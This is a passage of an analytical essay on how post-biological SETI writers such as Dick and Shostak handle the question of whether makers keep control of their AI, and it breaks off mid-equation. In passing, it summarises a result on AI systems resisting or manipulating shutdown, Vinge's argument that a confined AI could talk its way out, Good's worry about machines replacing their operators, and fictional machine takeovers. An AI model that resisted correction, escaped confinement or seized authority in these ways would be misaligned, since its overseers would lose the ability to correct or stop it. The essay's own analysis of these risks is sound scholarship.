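# How the post-biological SETI literature treats control and alignment of AI

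## The post-biological thesis and the question of who controls the machines

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the attempt to detect technological civilizations beyond Earth, mostly by looking for radio signals or laser pulses that nature would not produce. The American astronomer Frank Drake made the first search in 1960. *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (Charbonneau, 2024) describes how Drake aimed an 85-foot radio telescope in West Virginia at two nearby Sun-like stars and listened near the 21-centimetre wavelength of hydrogen. He found no signal, and no later search has confirmed one.

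Several writers in the field think that most intelligence in the universe is artificial, or "post-biological", and that searchers have pictured the wrong kind of being. In their view, biological species build thinking machines, which then outlast or replace their builders. They have written a good deal about where these machines would live and how long they would last, but much less about whether the builders stayed in control of them.

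### The Drake equation and the Fermi paradox

In 1961, at a meeting in Green Bank, Drake presented an equation to organise discussion of how many civilizations there might be to find:

$$N = R_* \times f_p \times n_e \times f_l \times f_i \times f_c \times L$$

$N$ is the number of technological civilizations in the Galaxy. $R_*$ is the rate at which suitable stars form, $f_p$ is the fraction of them with planets, and $n_e$ is the number of planets per system fit for life. $f_l$ is the fraction of those planets on which life appears, $f_i$ is the fraction of those with life that produce intelligence, and $f_c$ is the fraction of those with intelligence that develop technology. $L$ is the lifetime of a technological civilization in years. If the first six factors multiply to one new civilization a year, $N$ equals $L$. For example, if civilizations last 10,000 years, the Galaxy holds 10,000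 of them at any moment.

Nobody knows the value of $L$. Steven Dick, a historian of science who later became NASA's chief historian, notes that humanity is the only data point and supports no more than "at least 100 years". Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, reports that Drake, Carl Sagan and others tended to assume about a million. In the 1960s the obvious threat to $L$ was nuclear war, but some people already saw machines as a threat too. In 1965 the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky warned of crises that could kill a young civilization. Charbonneau records that one of his examples was "a crisis precipitated by the creation of artificial intelligent beings". In the post-biological literature, such machines mostly appear instead as what lets a civilization last.

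The Fermi paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler later argued that a civilization with space travel should be able to colonise the Galaxy in a few million years, a small fraction of the Galaxy's age, so somebody should have arrived by now. Tipler concluded that extraterrestrials do not exist. Others have looked for reasons why they might exist but remain unseen. One possibility is that they are machines, which need no habitable planets and may have no interest in talking to us.

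The argument that most intelligence is artificial rests on time. If a technological species remains biological for about a thousand years before its machines surpass it, and the civilization then goes on for a billion, the biological phase takes up

$$\frac{10^3\ \text{years}}{10^9\ \text{years}} = 10^{-6}$$

of its history. From roughly these figures Dick infers that only one civilization in a million is biological. The millionth depends entirely on the billion, for which there is no evidence. The majority is sturdier. With a lifetime of only 10,000 years, nine tenths of the history would still be post-biological, provided that the transition happens at all and that nothing reverses it.

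This arithmetic concerns the number of minds, not who controls them. In Tipler's version of the paradox, the colonists are self-reproducing probes with roughly human intelligence which, as Dick points out, remain under the control of a biological species. If those probes filled a galaxy, nearly every mind in it would be artificial, but biological beings would still be in charge. Showing that most intelligence is artificial therefore doesn't by itself show that its makers lost control.

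### The texts

Most of the argument comes from four bodies of work of different kinds. Dick's is a 2003 paper in the *International Journal of Astrobiology*. He argues from the age of the universe and from a general principle about culture, that societies will improve intelligence wherever they can.

Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, argues from the pace of human technology. His main text is the 2009 conference paper *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care*, which *Acta Astronautica* printed in 2010. In the abstract, he argues that a species develops synthetic intelligence soon after it invents communication technology, so searches of habitable planets chase "a very short-lived prey". He wrote more bluntly in *Introduction*, a brief 2017 journal editorial, "We are engineering our successors".

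The most technical of the four is *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, by Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, and Robert Bradbury, of the Aeiveos Corporation in Seattle. It circulated in 2005 and appeared in *New Astronomy* in 2006. Ćirković and Bradbury start from Dick's principle and add the physics of computation. Computers work more efficiently in the cold, so civilizations that care about computing should move towards the cold outskirts of the Galaxy, where few people have looked.

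The philosopher of mind Susan Schneider wrote two book chapters, *Alien Minds* (2015) and *Superintelligent AI and the Postbiological Cosmos Approach* (2017), and a magazine essay, *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020; first published in December 2016). The essay discusses the control of AI by name, and Schneider concludes from this that humanity should be wary of Active SETI, the deliberate sending of signals to possible extraterrestrials.

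These differences of genre matter when judging what a text leaves out. A journal paper that spends several pages on theories of cultural evolution has room for a theory of how creators lose their authority, unlike an editorial of a few paragraphs or a conference abstract.

Definitions of "post-biological" also differ. Dick means intelligence that has evolved beyond flesh and blood to AI. Ćirković and Bradbury mean a civilization whose mode of evolution has become deliberate, even if it keeps all its biological material. Schneider, in Nautilus, prefers "postbiological" to "artificial" because she wants to include a biological mind that has enhanced itself to superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Her wider definition matters for control because a mind that enhances itself has no separate maker who could lose control of it.

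### Control and alignment

Control is the creators' lasting ability to decide what their AI does, including the ability to correct or stop it. Alignment is the match between what the AI pursues and what its creators intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of thought about catastrophic risk from AI, defines an aligned system slightly more broadly, as one that behaves according to the values of some particular person, institution or humanity as a whole. It describes achieving this as a still open problem.

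A machine can be under its owner's control and still have the wrong goal. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, gave an early example. His 1960 paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* describes an imaginary bottle factory programmed to maximize productivity. The factory does exactly what its program requires, and the unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have shut the factory down on any day of those six months.

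In a variation of this case, the program tracks demand perfectly and makes only the bottles the owner would want, but he cannot switch the factory off or rewrite its instructions. The program is well aligned yet outside his control. This does no harm as long as the goal stays right and the owner never changes his mind.

Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947) is about how badly that second arrangement can go. Its robots have one directive, to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They carry it out by interfering in every part of human life and lobotomising those who resist. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about danger from AI, classes the story as a failure of goals, since the directive left out most of what people value. That seems right, but it is also a failure of control, because nobody could stop the robots and correct the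 directive.

Wiener saw that controlling a machine takes more than a working off switch, because people must also know in time that they need to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. If a machine works faster than its operators can follow, they may learn too late that they should turn it off. And if they cannot interfere once the machine has started, he concluded, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire. Alignment therefore matters most when people have the least control. The machines of the post-biological thesis would be an extreme case, since they would be far cleverer than their makers and would run for millions of years.

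A machine's goals in turn affect whether anyone can stop it. Burden and colleagues summarise a result by Nate Soares and others about an AI that maximises some measure of value and has a shutdown button. If the AI assigns too little value to shutdown, it resists. If it assigns too much, it tries to get its overseers to press the button. If its designers tune the values so that it is indifferent to shutdown, it takes large risks and forces a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. In each case the AI lacks what researchers call corrigibility, a readiness to let its overseers correct it.

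Schneider uses the term "control problem", which she takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for both alignment and control. In a February 2015 interview, UConn Today's *Philosopher Ponders 'Alien Minds' for NASA*, she explained it as the problem of creating AI that will work for humanity's survival and not destroy humanity inadvertently, which is a question of alignment. In Nautilus, she described it as the problem of how to control an AI that is inscrutable and vastly superior to us. Solving one problem need not solve the other, because a perfectly contained machine may still have terrible goals and a benevolent one may refuse orders.

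### Loss of control, handover and merger

Creators can stop deciding what their machines do in three ways. In a loss of control, authority passes to the machines against the creators' will, or without the creators ever deciding that it should. In a handover, the creators knowingly and willingly give authority to the machines. In a merger, creators and machines become one kind of being through implants, the gradual replacement of brain tissue, or uploading (copying a mind into a computer).

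Two pages of Dick's paper contain examples of all of them. He quotes Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway, who wrote in 1966 that a society which builds highly intelligent automata must resign itself to domination by them. He also cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects willing people to have their brains scanned and live on as software. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, is harder to place. In *Mind Children* (1988), he describes the human race as "usurped by its own artificial progeny", which implies that humans lose control. A little later, he describes it as the proud ancestor of machines that will go out to meet the challenges of the larger universe, which suggests that humans hand something on. Words such as "successor", "descendant" and "transition" fit either account, so using them doesn't show which one an author believes.

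Consent is hard to apply in these definitions because a species may have nobody entitled to decide on its behalf. A thousand companies and ministries could each hand a little more of their work to machines, for good local reasons, until no human institution could act without them. That would count as loss of control, even though every step was voluntary and no machine rebelled, because nobody chose the result.

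Another case fits none of the routes. The creators might keep full control until a plague or an asteroid kills them, and their machines might carry on, so the universe would still fill with artificial intelligence.

### Five questions for each text

With these distinctions in hand, a reader can put the same five questions to every author.

1. Who decides once the machines surpass their makers? It may be the makers, the machines or some merged being. An author may also leave the matter blank, which is worth knowing.
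2. By which route did that come about?
3. Does the author give a reason? Superior intelligence alone is only the start of one. Wiener went a step further when he compared the machine to a clever Greek slave with a dull Roman master. The master wants the slave to be intelligent and also subservient, and Wiener thought that nobody can have both completely.
4. Does the author's conclusion need it? Conclusions about SETI are often advice on where to point a telescope. A computer at the cold edge of the Galaxy runs just as efficiently whether or not it takes orders.
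5. Does the author treat the machines' goals as something the makers could set? To predict that machines will seek knowledge, or will ignore us, is to assign them a goal. That goal has to come from somewhere, and the makers' design is one candidate.

### What each author could have read

It would be unfair to hold a paper of 2003 to the standards of a book of 2014. Warnings about machines are old, and Samuel Butler was already calling for their destruction in 1863, but the literature on how to keep control of them grew slowly. Its main dates, most of them from Muehlhauser and from Burden and colleagues, are these:

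- 1951: Alan Turing expects that machines will at some stage take control. He does mention a remedy, which Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes: "turning off the power at strategic moments".
- 1960: Wiener's article appears in *Science*. Besides the bottle factory, it describes checkers programs that learn to beat the person who programmed them after 10 to 20 hours, and so escape that person's full control.
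- 1965: The statistician I. J. Good describes an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. In 1959 he had already written that the important thing was to give such machines the aim of serving human beings.
- 1970: Good explains why the power switch may fail. The machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots, so people must watch its "motivation".
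- 1993: The writer Vernor Vinge argues that confinement will not work either, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers will eventually talk its way out.
- 2001: Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, sets out a design for an AI with benevolent goals.
- 2008: Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) takes the subject into an Oxford University Press volume, *Global Catastrophic Risks*.
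- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gathers the arguments into one book and brings them to a wide public.

Dick's reference list includes Butler, MacGowan and Ordway, Moravec and Kurzweil, but not Wiener, Good or Vinge, whose work he could have read. But Burden and colleagues call most of the thinking before 2000 extremely speculative and date the more rigorous work to the following decade, so a historian writing in 2003 had no established field to consult. Ćirković and Bradbury were not much better off in 2005. They knew Vinge at least as a novelist, and credit his *A Fire Upon the Deep* with the idea that advanced civilizations live at the Galaxy's edge.

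The excuse is weaker for later work. Ćirković and Bostrom edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which has a chapter on the problem of giving AI the right goals. Shostak gave his conference paper a year later, and his editorial came out three years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Schneider had the most earlier work to draw on, and the abstract of *Alien Minds* lists *Superintelligence* among the things the chapter discusses.

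## Steven Dick: intelligence will be improved, so machines will prevail

Dick first presented his hypothesis at a SETI meeting in New Jersey in April 2002. He was working at the US Naval Observatory when the *International Journal of Astrobiology* published the paper in June 2003 as *Cultural evolution, the postbiological universe and SETI*. NASA reprinted it under its present title in a 2009 book, *Cosmos and Culture*.

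Dick begins by criticizing the method of SETI researchers, who had long said that extraterrestrials would be older and wiser than humans but kept looking for beings with roughly human technology. He finds this understandable, since people can only search with the instruments they have, but he thinks the researchers didn't follow their argument to its conclusion. He asks for "Stapledonian" thinking, after the British novelist Olaf Stapledon, who traced the evolution of minds and societies over cosmic timescales.

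Dick defines a postbiological universe as one in which most intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood. He argues for it from three premises: extraterrestrial intelligence could be several billion years old; technological civilizations last more than 100 years, and probably much longer; and in the long run cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution and produces something far beyond biological intelligence.

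### Age and lifetime

Dick supports the first premise by estimating when intelligence could first have appeared. The universe is 13.7 billion years old. The first stars were huge and short-lived, but he assumes that the oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago, when there were already enough heavy elements for rocky planets. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, roughly as long as it took on Earth, it could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago. For the Milky Way, he estimates four to five billion years ago.

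Dick takes his range for the maximum age of a civilization, 1.7 billion to 8 billion years, from figures other astronomers had published. The low figure doesn't belong there, because Ray Norris had offered it as the median age. As Dick says, though, an error of a billion years makes no difference to an argument about culture, which can transform a civilization in a few thousand years.

Dick is optimistic that civilizations can survive to such an age. Particular civilizations on Earth have fallen, but human civilization as a whole has lasted five thousand years, and he thinks some of it would survive even a nuclear war. Natural disasters worry him more. An impact big enough to bring down civilization might come every 300,000 years, and a mass extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs every few tens of millions. A civilization that cannot overcome such events therefore has an $L$ between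 100 years and tens of millions of years. One that can, or that has settled a self-sufficient group in space, might last for billions.

This list of dangers does not include rebellious machines, perhaps partly because of how $L$ is defined. $L$ measures the lifetime of a technological civilization. If machines overthrew their makers and carried on, the civilization would still be technological, so the coup would not shorten $L$. The crisis that Shklovsky feared, in which a young society dies of its own artificial beings, would shorten it. Dick remarks that the prevalence of AI "may be critical to L" but does not say whether it would make $L$ longer or shorter.

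### The Intelligence Principle

Dick's argument depends mostly on cultural evolution, and he admits how little anyone knows about it. He reviews sociobiology, the coevolution of genes and culture, memetics (the theory that ideas replicate and compete as genes do) and several other programmes, and concludes that none is widely accepted. Even a good theory would probably not predict humanity's future, let alone an alien society's. He can therefore only extrapolate present trends, with the help of very general evolutionary ideas.

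Dick picks out AI from these trends because the others contribute to it. Nanotechnology will help people build efficient AI, and space travel will spread it. Genetic engineering could also raise intelligence, but only as far as the structure of the human brain allows. He then states the Intelligence Principle, which he calls the central principle of cultural evolution. According to this principle, maintaining, improving and perpetuating knowledge and intelligence is the main force driving culture, and "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved".

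Dick draws evidence from everyday life, where people and societies seek better education, information and technology because these bring advantages. He also draws on prehistory, when intelligence allowed *Homo sapiens* to outcompete the other hominids. Since the capacity of the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years, any quick gain in intelligence now has to come from culture.

The Principle is easy to doubt as a law about what every society will choose. Dick makes a better argument when he says that any society given the opportunity to increase intelligence would do so, "or fail to do so at its own peril". The added peril turns a claim about motives into a claim about selection. Suppose that a hundred societies could build advanced AI and ninety refuse. The ten that go ahead get better science, medicine and weapons. Over a few thousand years, many of the others fall behind, change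 their minds or disappear. Somebody who surveys the societies late enough finds mostly ones that went ahead, whatever the majority wanted at the start. The argument doesn't require a universal desire for knowledge, and it allows for many exceptions.

Dick's argument requires some kind of competition. States on one planet plainly compete, but civilizations a thousand light years apart may not, and one that stopped at the pocket calculator could continue undisturbed as long as no other civilization reached it. Natural hazards might provide some of the selection instead, since a society that refuses to become more intelligent may be unable to deflect an asteroid that a more intelligent one would have seen coming. That would favour intelligence even without rivals, but only up to the level needed to survive the hazard.

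Dick also writes that if a society fails to improve its intelligence, its cultural evolution may end "in the presence of competing forces like AI". He doesn't make clear whose AI he means. If it belongs to a rival society, he is describing an ordinary arms race. If it is the society's own AI, it is already competing with the people who built it, so Dick's argument begins after they have lost control.

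### The stages and the one-in-a-million ratio

Dick derives a timetable from the Principle and the forecasts of AI researchers. He counts $L$ from the start of the electronic computer age, which on Earth nearly coincided with the start of radio communication.

| Lifetime $L$ in years | Stage of cultural evolution | Effect on SETI |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Biological | Civilizations are scarce but at a comparable level, so radio and optical searches could work |
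| 100 to 1,000 | Hybrid of machine and biology (cyborg) | Hybrid techniques |
| Over 1,000 | Postbiological | Advanced AI, with direct radio or optical contact unlikely |

Dick's boundaries are round numbers that the evidence does not fix precisely. Moravec expected machines as complex as people within a century, and Tipler, writing in 1994, expected one as intelligent as a human in about thirty years. Allowing a thousand years is sensible, given that these forecasts came from enthusiasts. Dick's confidence varies, though. He calls a postbiological universe "possible" if $L$ exceeds a few hundred or a few thousand years. A few lines later, he says a civilization older than 1,000 years has "almost certainly" made the transition. In the summary he calls it "likely", then concedes in the next paragraph that nobody can predict even our own species' cultural evolution in the near future.

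Dick's table and the prose around it suggest different histories of control. The table's cyborg stage between flesh and machine looks like a merger. But the prose explains the lower limit as the time a civilization needs to "conceive, design, construct, and launch their intelligent machines", which implies that the machines are separate objects that can have owners. Dick would also like to keep the phrase "interstellar humanity", provided that "humanity" includes our artificial progeny. Under that definition, humanity could never lose control to the machines, because they would also count as humanity.

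The one-in-a-million figure starts as a ratio between the lengths of the biological and postbiological phases. To turn it into a ratio of civilizations, one has to assume that new civilizations appear at a steady rate, say $r$ per year, and that all of them pass through both phases. At any moment there are then about

$$\frac{r \times 10^3}{r \times 10^9} = 10^{-6}$$

biological civilizations for every postbiological one, and the unknown rate cancels out. Dick doesn't spell this out, and the assumption that every civilization survives is generous. The result can stand some damage, however. If only one civilization in a thousand gets through its first millennium, biological civilizations still make up only about a thousandth of the total.

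Dick gives no rule for classifying civilizations that include both biological beings and intelligent machines. Suppose a biological species owns a trillion obedient machines, each more intelligent than any of its members. That civilization is postbiological if we go by what most of its minds are, but biological if we go by who runs it. Dick's ratio is a ratio of civilizations, so without a rule for such cases, we can't read it as a statement about who is in charge.

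### Four forecasts and one conclusion

To show where AI is heading, Dick quotes people who had thought about its future, beginning with Samuel Butler, who complained in 1863 that people were becoming more subservient to machines day by day. MacGowan and Ordway say that a society can escape domination by its automata only by keeping them stupid and regularly destroying them or wiping their memories. Moravec foresees a robotic takeover, like the genetic takeover in which RNA or DNA may have displaced a more primitive system such as clay. Kurzweil foresees a takeover without hostility, through voluntary uploading. Tipler does not necessarily foresee a takeover, and thinks the machines will enhance our well-being.

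The four accounts give the makers different futures. In MacGowan and Ordway's, they survive but take orders from the machines. In Moravec's, cultural change has swept them away, and their "mind children" carry on without them. In Kurzweil's, they have become the machines. In Tipler's, they survive and are better off than before, and nothing Dick reports suggests that they have stopped giving the instructions.

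Dick nevertheless writes that Kurzweil "came to a similar conclusion" to Moravec's, and credits his own final result to the insights of "Moravec, Kurzweil, and Tipler among others". They all expect machines at least as intelligent as people, and their agreement is some evidence for this because they disagree about so much else. But they differ on whether the makers will keep their authority, so their agreement can't support a claim about that.

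Tipler fits the list worst. The definition of a postbiological universe requires that intelligent life has "evolved beyond" flesh and blood. The people in Tipler's forecast build equipment cleverer than themselves but remain biological.

The forecasts from Moravec and Kurzweil also depend on "strong AI", which Dick defines as the position that people can build machines functionally equivalent to human intelligence. He acknowledges that philosophers dispute it, but answers that it will prove "increasingly true" the more time there is for development. More time wouldn't help if such machines are impossible, but his answer is fair if they are only very difficult to build, since old extraterrestrial civilizations would have had plenty of time.

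### Moral and ethical brakes

Dick considers whether people might decide against letting machines replace them. He admits that Moravec and Kurzweil may underestimate "the moral and ethical brakes on technological inertia". Americans fight bitterly over abortion, and replacing the species is a far larger matter. He cites the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who argued in 2002 for regulating biotechnology to preserve human nature. Dick adds that biotechnology is tame compared with what AI might do.

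Dick replies that such objections "fail to take into account cultural evolution", and may lose their force over the longer term "as the Intelligence Principle asserts itself". As it stands, this is circular, because the objection is that ethics may prevent societies from improving intelligence wherever they can, and Dick answers with the principle that societies improve intelligence wherever they can. Moral rules, like computers, are products of cultural evolution, so appealing to cultural evolution alone doesn't show that computers will prevail over them.

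The length of time involved offers a better defence. Suppose that a society bans advanced AI, and that in any given century the ban has one chance in a thousand of failing. It will probably hold for several centuries. Over a million years, which is 10,000 centuries, the chance that it never fails is

$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.000045$$

Restraint looks hopeless on the timescales Dick has in mind if a single failure releases machine intelligence permanently and the risk of failure stays constant. But a society might notice a lapse and reverse it. And a ban that has lasted 10,000 years, perhaps with simpler machines to enforce it, may be much less likely to fail in its next century than it was in its first.

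This defence does not address another kind of restraint. A society could build the most intelligent machines it knows how to build and forbid them only to act without permission. It would be fully following the Intelligence Principle. However strong the Principle's effect over the centuries, it would give the society no reason to drop the rule, because nobody would have to break the rule to make the machines more intelligent.

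Dick ends the passage by suggesting that nobody a thousand years ago would have predicted space travel or genetic engineering, because nobody had the concepts. Thomas Aquinas, he says, suffered from a failure of imagination just as we do. New concepts will presumably arrive in the next thousand years too. Yet he concludes that AI will still be a predominating factor in the year 3001, barring an upheaval comparable to the birth of western science. The history he cites seems to count at least as much against that forecast as for it.

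### Asimov's robots, the Berserkers and HAL

Dick asks how the machines would behave only after concluding that they will prevail. He writes that each machine could pass everything it knows to its successor, which would make them effectively immortal. They would also have "the capacity for great good or evil" over a domain far larger than any biological being's. He presumes that how they would use this capacity is "a value question no less than for humans", and he takes his illustrations from science fiction.

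Isaac Asimov's robots travel the galaxy trying to influence events for the better. Dick notes that people still control them to some extent through the second of Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which requires a robot to obey human orders, and that the zeroth law forbids them to allow harm to humanity. The second law gives people control, while the zeroth is an attempt at alignment. The two can conflict, since a robot must disobey an order it judges harmful to humanity. Asimov was writing fiction and could simply stipulate that his robots had both laws built in, but the paper doesn't discuss how a real designer might build them in.

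Dick makes his clearest remark about where a machine's goals come from when he introduces Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers, fictional near-sentient machines programmed to seek out and destroy life. AI might have dark purposes, he writes, "through the programming of its parent biologicals or through its own evolution". In the first case, the machine is doing what its makers asked. In the second, its makers might have specified the right goal and still see it disappear after the machine has redesigned itself for some generations. Dick mentions both possibilities in half a sentence, then moves on to the writer David Brin's point that such probes would explain why searches have found only silence.

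HAL, the computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, harms the people it works with. Dick calls it "a disastrous postbiological" that violated Asimov's three laws, though HAL belongs to another author's universe, where nobody had given it those laws. Dick is interested in why Clarke, whose fiction is full of extraterrestrials, gave AI so small a part in it. Perhaps Clarke's imagination failed him, or he saw AI as a passing stage on the way to something higher, such as the disembodied intelligence that humans help to build in *The City and the Stars*. Dick does not discuss why HAL's designers had not made it safer.

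### Improving intelligence without giving up authority

Tipler's interstellar probes show what is missing from Dick's argument better than the fiction does. In Tipler's picture, the probes stay under biological control, and their absence means that there are no extraterrestrials. Dick disputes that inference and says that if extraterrestrials do exist, cultural evolution may have led to a universe in which "machines are the predominant intelligence". The biological species that controlled the probes no longer appears in this picture. Dick gives reasons to doubt that the Galaxy is empty, but none to doubt that the species would keep control of its probes.

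Dick argues that societies improve intelligence when they can and that machines can become more intelligent than brains, so the most intelligent things in an old civilization will be machines. To conclude that machines will run the universe, he also needs the premise that authority passes to whatever is most intelligent, which he doesn't argue for. The closest the paper comes is the example of *Homo sapiens*, whose intelligence let it outcompete its relatives and "dominate the planet". But the other hominids did not design *Homo sapiens*, choose its aims or have the ability to switch it off. Their fate suggests that intelligence wins contests between independent parties, but it is disputed whether an AI would be independent of its makers.

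It is also unclear whose intelligence is supposed to improve, though separate machines do not take charge on either of two readings. Dick distinguishes the knowledge that groups pursue every day from species-level intelligence, which depends on the brain, and says he mainly means the species. If the species itself has to become more intelligent, it must enhance its members or merge with its machines, and building separate machines would not count. If a society only needs more intelligence at its disposal, separate machines are enough. For example, a ministry that gets excellent forecasts from a computer has more intelligence to draw on, but its officials are no brighter and the minister still decides how to act on the forecasts.

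Miletić (2015), in *Extraterrestrial artificial intelligences and humanity's cosmic future*, accepts the Principle as the driving factor of cultural evolution everywhere, but he expects machines to retain their makers' intentions. He predicts that advanced civilizations will explore the Galaxy with intelligent, self-replicating probes. Since a biological species must have designed the first of these, he reasons, they would carry its programmed goals and the marks of its culture as well as a rational nature of their own. He hopes to predict a probe's behaviour partly from the kind of culture that might have built it. He also thinks nobody can tell whether an alien culture would reject the postbiological phase on religious or philosophical grounds, so he leaves open whether moral objections could hold it back, a question Dick tries to settle.

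Dick doesn't make this argument, but one could try to extend the warning about peril to supply the missing premise. Machines that have to wait for approval from slow biological masters might lose to machines that act at once, in which case a society would also keep control at its own peril. The argument is serious, but it would have to show that the delay harms a society more than catching its machines' mistakes helps it, and that competition stays fierce enough for the difference to matter.

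Some of Dick's conclusions depend on it more than others. He advises searchers not to confine themselves to planets around Sun-like stars, because machines can tolerate vacuum, radiation and extreme temperatures. This advice is sound whether or not the machines take orders, although owners who live on a planet might want some of them nearby.

Dick's conclusions about contact, however, depend on who controls the machines. He thinks the machines would be unlikely to want to communicate by electromagnetic signals with "embryonic biologicals like humans", and would be more interested in receiving messages than in sending them. Humans might be left to intercept the machines' transmissions to each other. But if a biological species still commands the machines, its wishes decide whether they transmit, and it may be as eager for contact as SETI astronomers are. Dick's proposed solution to the Fermi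 paradox is a universe "in which the psychology of biological beings no longer rules". This requires the biological beings to have stopped giving the orders or stopped being biological, however clever and numerous the machines are. Dick quotes people who forecast one or the other, but he offers no argument of his own that either must happen.

### Tough's response and Dick's later versions

Allen Tough, a futurist at the University of Toronto, published a reply in the proceedings of the 2002 meeting. In *Post-biological Implications for SETI*, Tough (2002) judged the hypothesis "quite likely, or at least quite possible" and drew five conclusions from it. Society should triple its support for SETI at once. Astronomers should point their telescopes at some places other than planets, and should study what leading thinkers say about the far future of AI. They should look for an alien probe in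 the solar system, since one has presumably arrived by now. Finally, they should issue friendly invitations in case a probe is already listening, as eighty scientists, students and artists were then doing on the web.

Tough adds that one or two long-lived civilizations, spreading gradually, could make a whole galaxy postbiological, a possibility the one-in-a-million calculation leaves out. Whether any biological species in such a galaxy still gave orders to the machines would depend on what happened on those civilizations' home planets billions of years ago, rather than on an average over many independent histories.

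Tough also urges SETI scientists to think about the "purposes, goals, values, ethics, projects, and missions" of superintelligences. He treats these as facts to discover and doesn't ask whether the machines' makers chose them. He guesses that the machines help young civilizations and teach them new ideas and values. Dick starts from the same hypothesis but expects them to have little wish to talk to us. The hypothesis can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't explain how the machines came to have goals. Tough recommends the computer scientist Bill Joy, among other thinkers, but doesn't discuss Joy's warning in 2000 that robotics could threaten human survival. The danger he does discuss is the chaos that might follow contact.

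Dick returned to the thesis several times. In the abstract of a 2006 lecture, *The Postbiological Universe*, he repeated the Intelligence Principle almost word for word and invited SETI scientists, social scientists and AI experts to look for its strengths and weaknesses. He published a paper with the same title in *Acta Astronautica* in 2008. One popular summary, Universe Today's *Is Our Universe Ruled by Artificial Intelligence?*, explains that sophisticated tools will eventually lead to AI "that outstrips its makers". Its headline goes further, from machines that are cleverer than their makers to machines that rule, and a reader of the 2003 paper could easily make the same inference.

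In *Don't expect ET to be like us*, a short essay for *New Scientist*, Dick (2008) was bolder than in his 2003 paper. It now seemed to him "inevitable" that we live in a postbiological universe, and he suggested that the idea's chief weakness may be that it is not bold enough. He listed its assumptions: that intelligence is the central driving force of culture, that strong AI is possible, that cultural evolution makes long-term progress, and that postbiologicals are not themselves subject to cultural evolution. The last contradicts the 2003 paper, where he wrote that they would keep evolving culturally because nothing in the universe stays static. The earlier view is more plausible, and it makes lasting alignment harder, since the goals that makers gave their machines could then change. The list does not include the assumption that makers lose or surrender their authority.

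By 2009 Dick had loosened his definition of a postbiological universe to one in which biological intelligence has been "augmented, replaced or substituted" by AI, in a passage Miletić quotes from *Futures*. The new wording covers opposite answers to the question of control, because people who augment themselves may still govern themselves, while people whom machines have replaced do not.

Dick does mention the danger of uncontrolled AI in *Astrobiology, Discovery, and Societal Impact* (2018). The index lists Nick Bostrom on three pages and "runaway" AI on two, one of them within an eight-page discussion of postbiological intelligence. It also has entries for the personhood of AI, its legal aspects and Asimov's laws, but none for control or alignment. In the introduction, Dick mentions that researchers in the United States and Europe are setting up programmes to study runaway AI. He cites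 these programmes and the Human Genome Project, which set aside 3 percent of its $3 billion for ethical, legal and social questions, as examples of the kind of preparation that the discovery of extraterrestrial life deserves.

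## Seth Shostak: inventing radio and then inventing successors

Shostak reaches much the same conclusion as Dick, but without a theory of culture. He takes a few dates from human history and assumes that other technological species follow a similar course. He has also explained his views to journalists and conference audiences since at least 2001, and is often franker with them than in his papers about what will happen to the inventors.

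### The timescale argument

Humans invented radio around 1900 and had electronic computers by 1945, and Shostak expects them to build thinking machines this century. In BBC News' *Alien hunters 'should look for artificial intelligence'*, he says that if humans are any example, a species builds thinking machines within a few hundred years of inventing radio.

A radio search can find a species only after it begins to transmit. Suppose that 300 years pass between its first transmitter and its first thinking machine, and that machines then go on transmitting for a million years. The biological share of the detectable time is

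$$\frac{300}{300 + 1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0003 = 0.03\%$$

If a signal came from a random moment in this history, the odds would be about 3,300 to one that machines had sent it. Gizmodo quotes Shostak as saying he has bet dozens of astronomers coffee that any alien signal will come from artificial life.

Shostak's argument doesn't depend on an accurate date for AI, because even a gap of 600 years between inventing radio and inventing AI would leave only 0.06 percent of the time biological. His estimates of when ordinary computers would match the processing power of a brain include 2040 and, in an interview with Abbasi (*SETI's Seth Shostak on How, When, and Where We Will Meet Aliens*), 2020. At a 2016 conference covered by Live Science, he offered 2100, 2150 and 2250 as possible dates for true AI and said that it "doesn't matter" which is right.

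The million-year figure matters far more and, like Dick's billion, has no evidence behind it. If the machines lasted only a thousand years, the biological share would be 23 percent. Shostak expects them to last because they can be repaired indefinitely. *ET machines sought by astronomer*, an Astrobio.net article about the 2010 paper, quotes him saying that they have "no obvious limits to the length of their existence". That is a fair point about hardware, but a civilization of repairable machines could still destroy itself in a war.

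A large share of the time also need not mean a large share of the signals. Let $d_b$ be the chance that searchers notice a biological civilization in a given year, and $d_m$ the chance that they notice a machine one. The expected ratio of machine detections to biological ones is then

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times d_m}{300 \times d_b}$$

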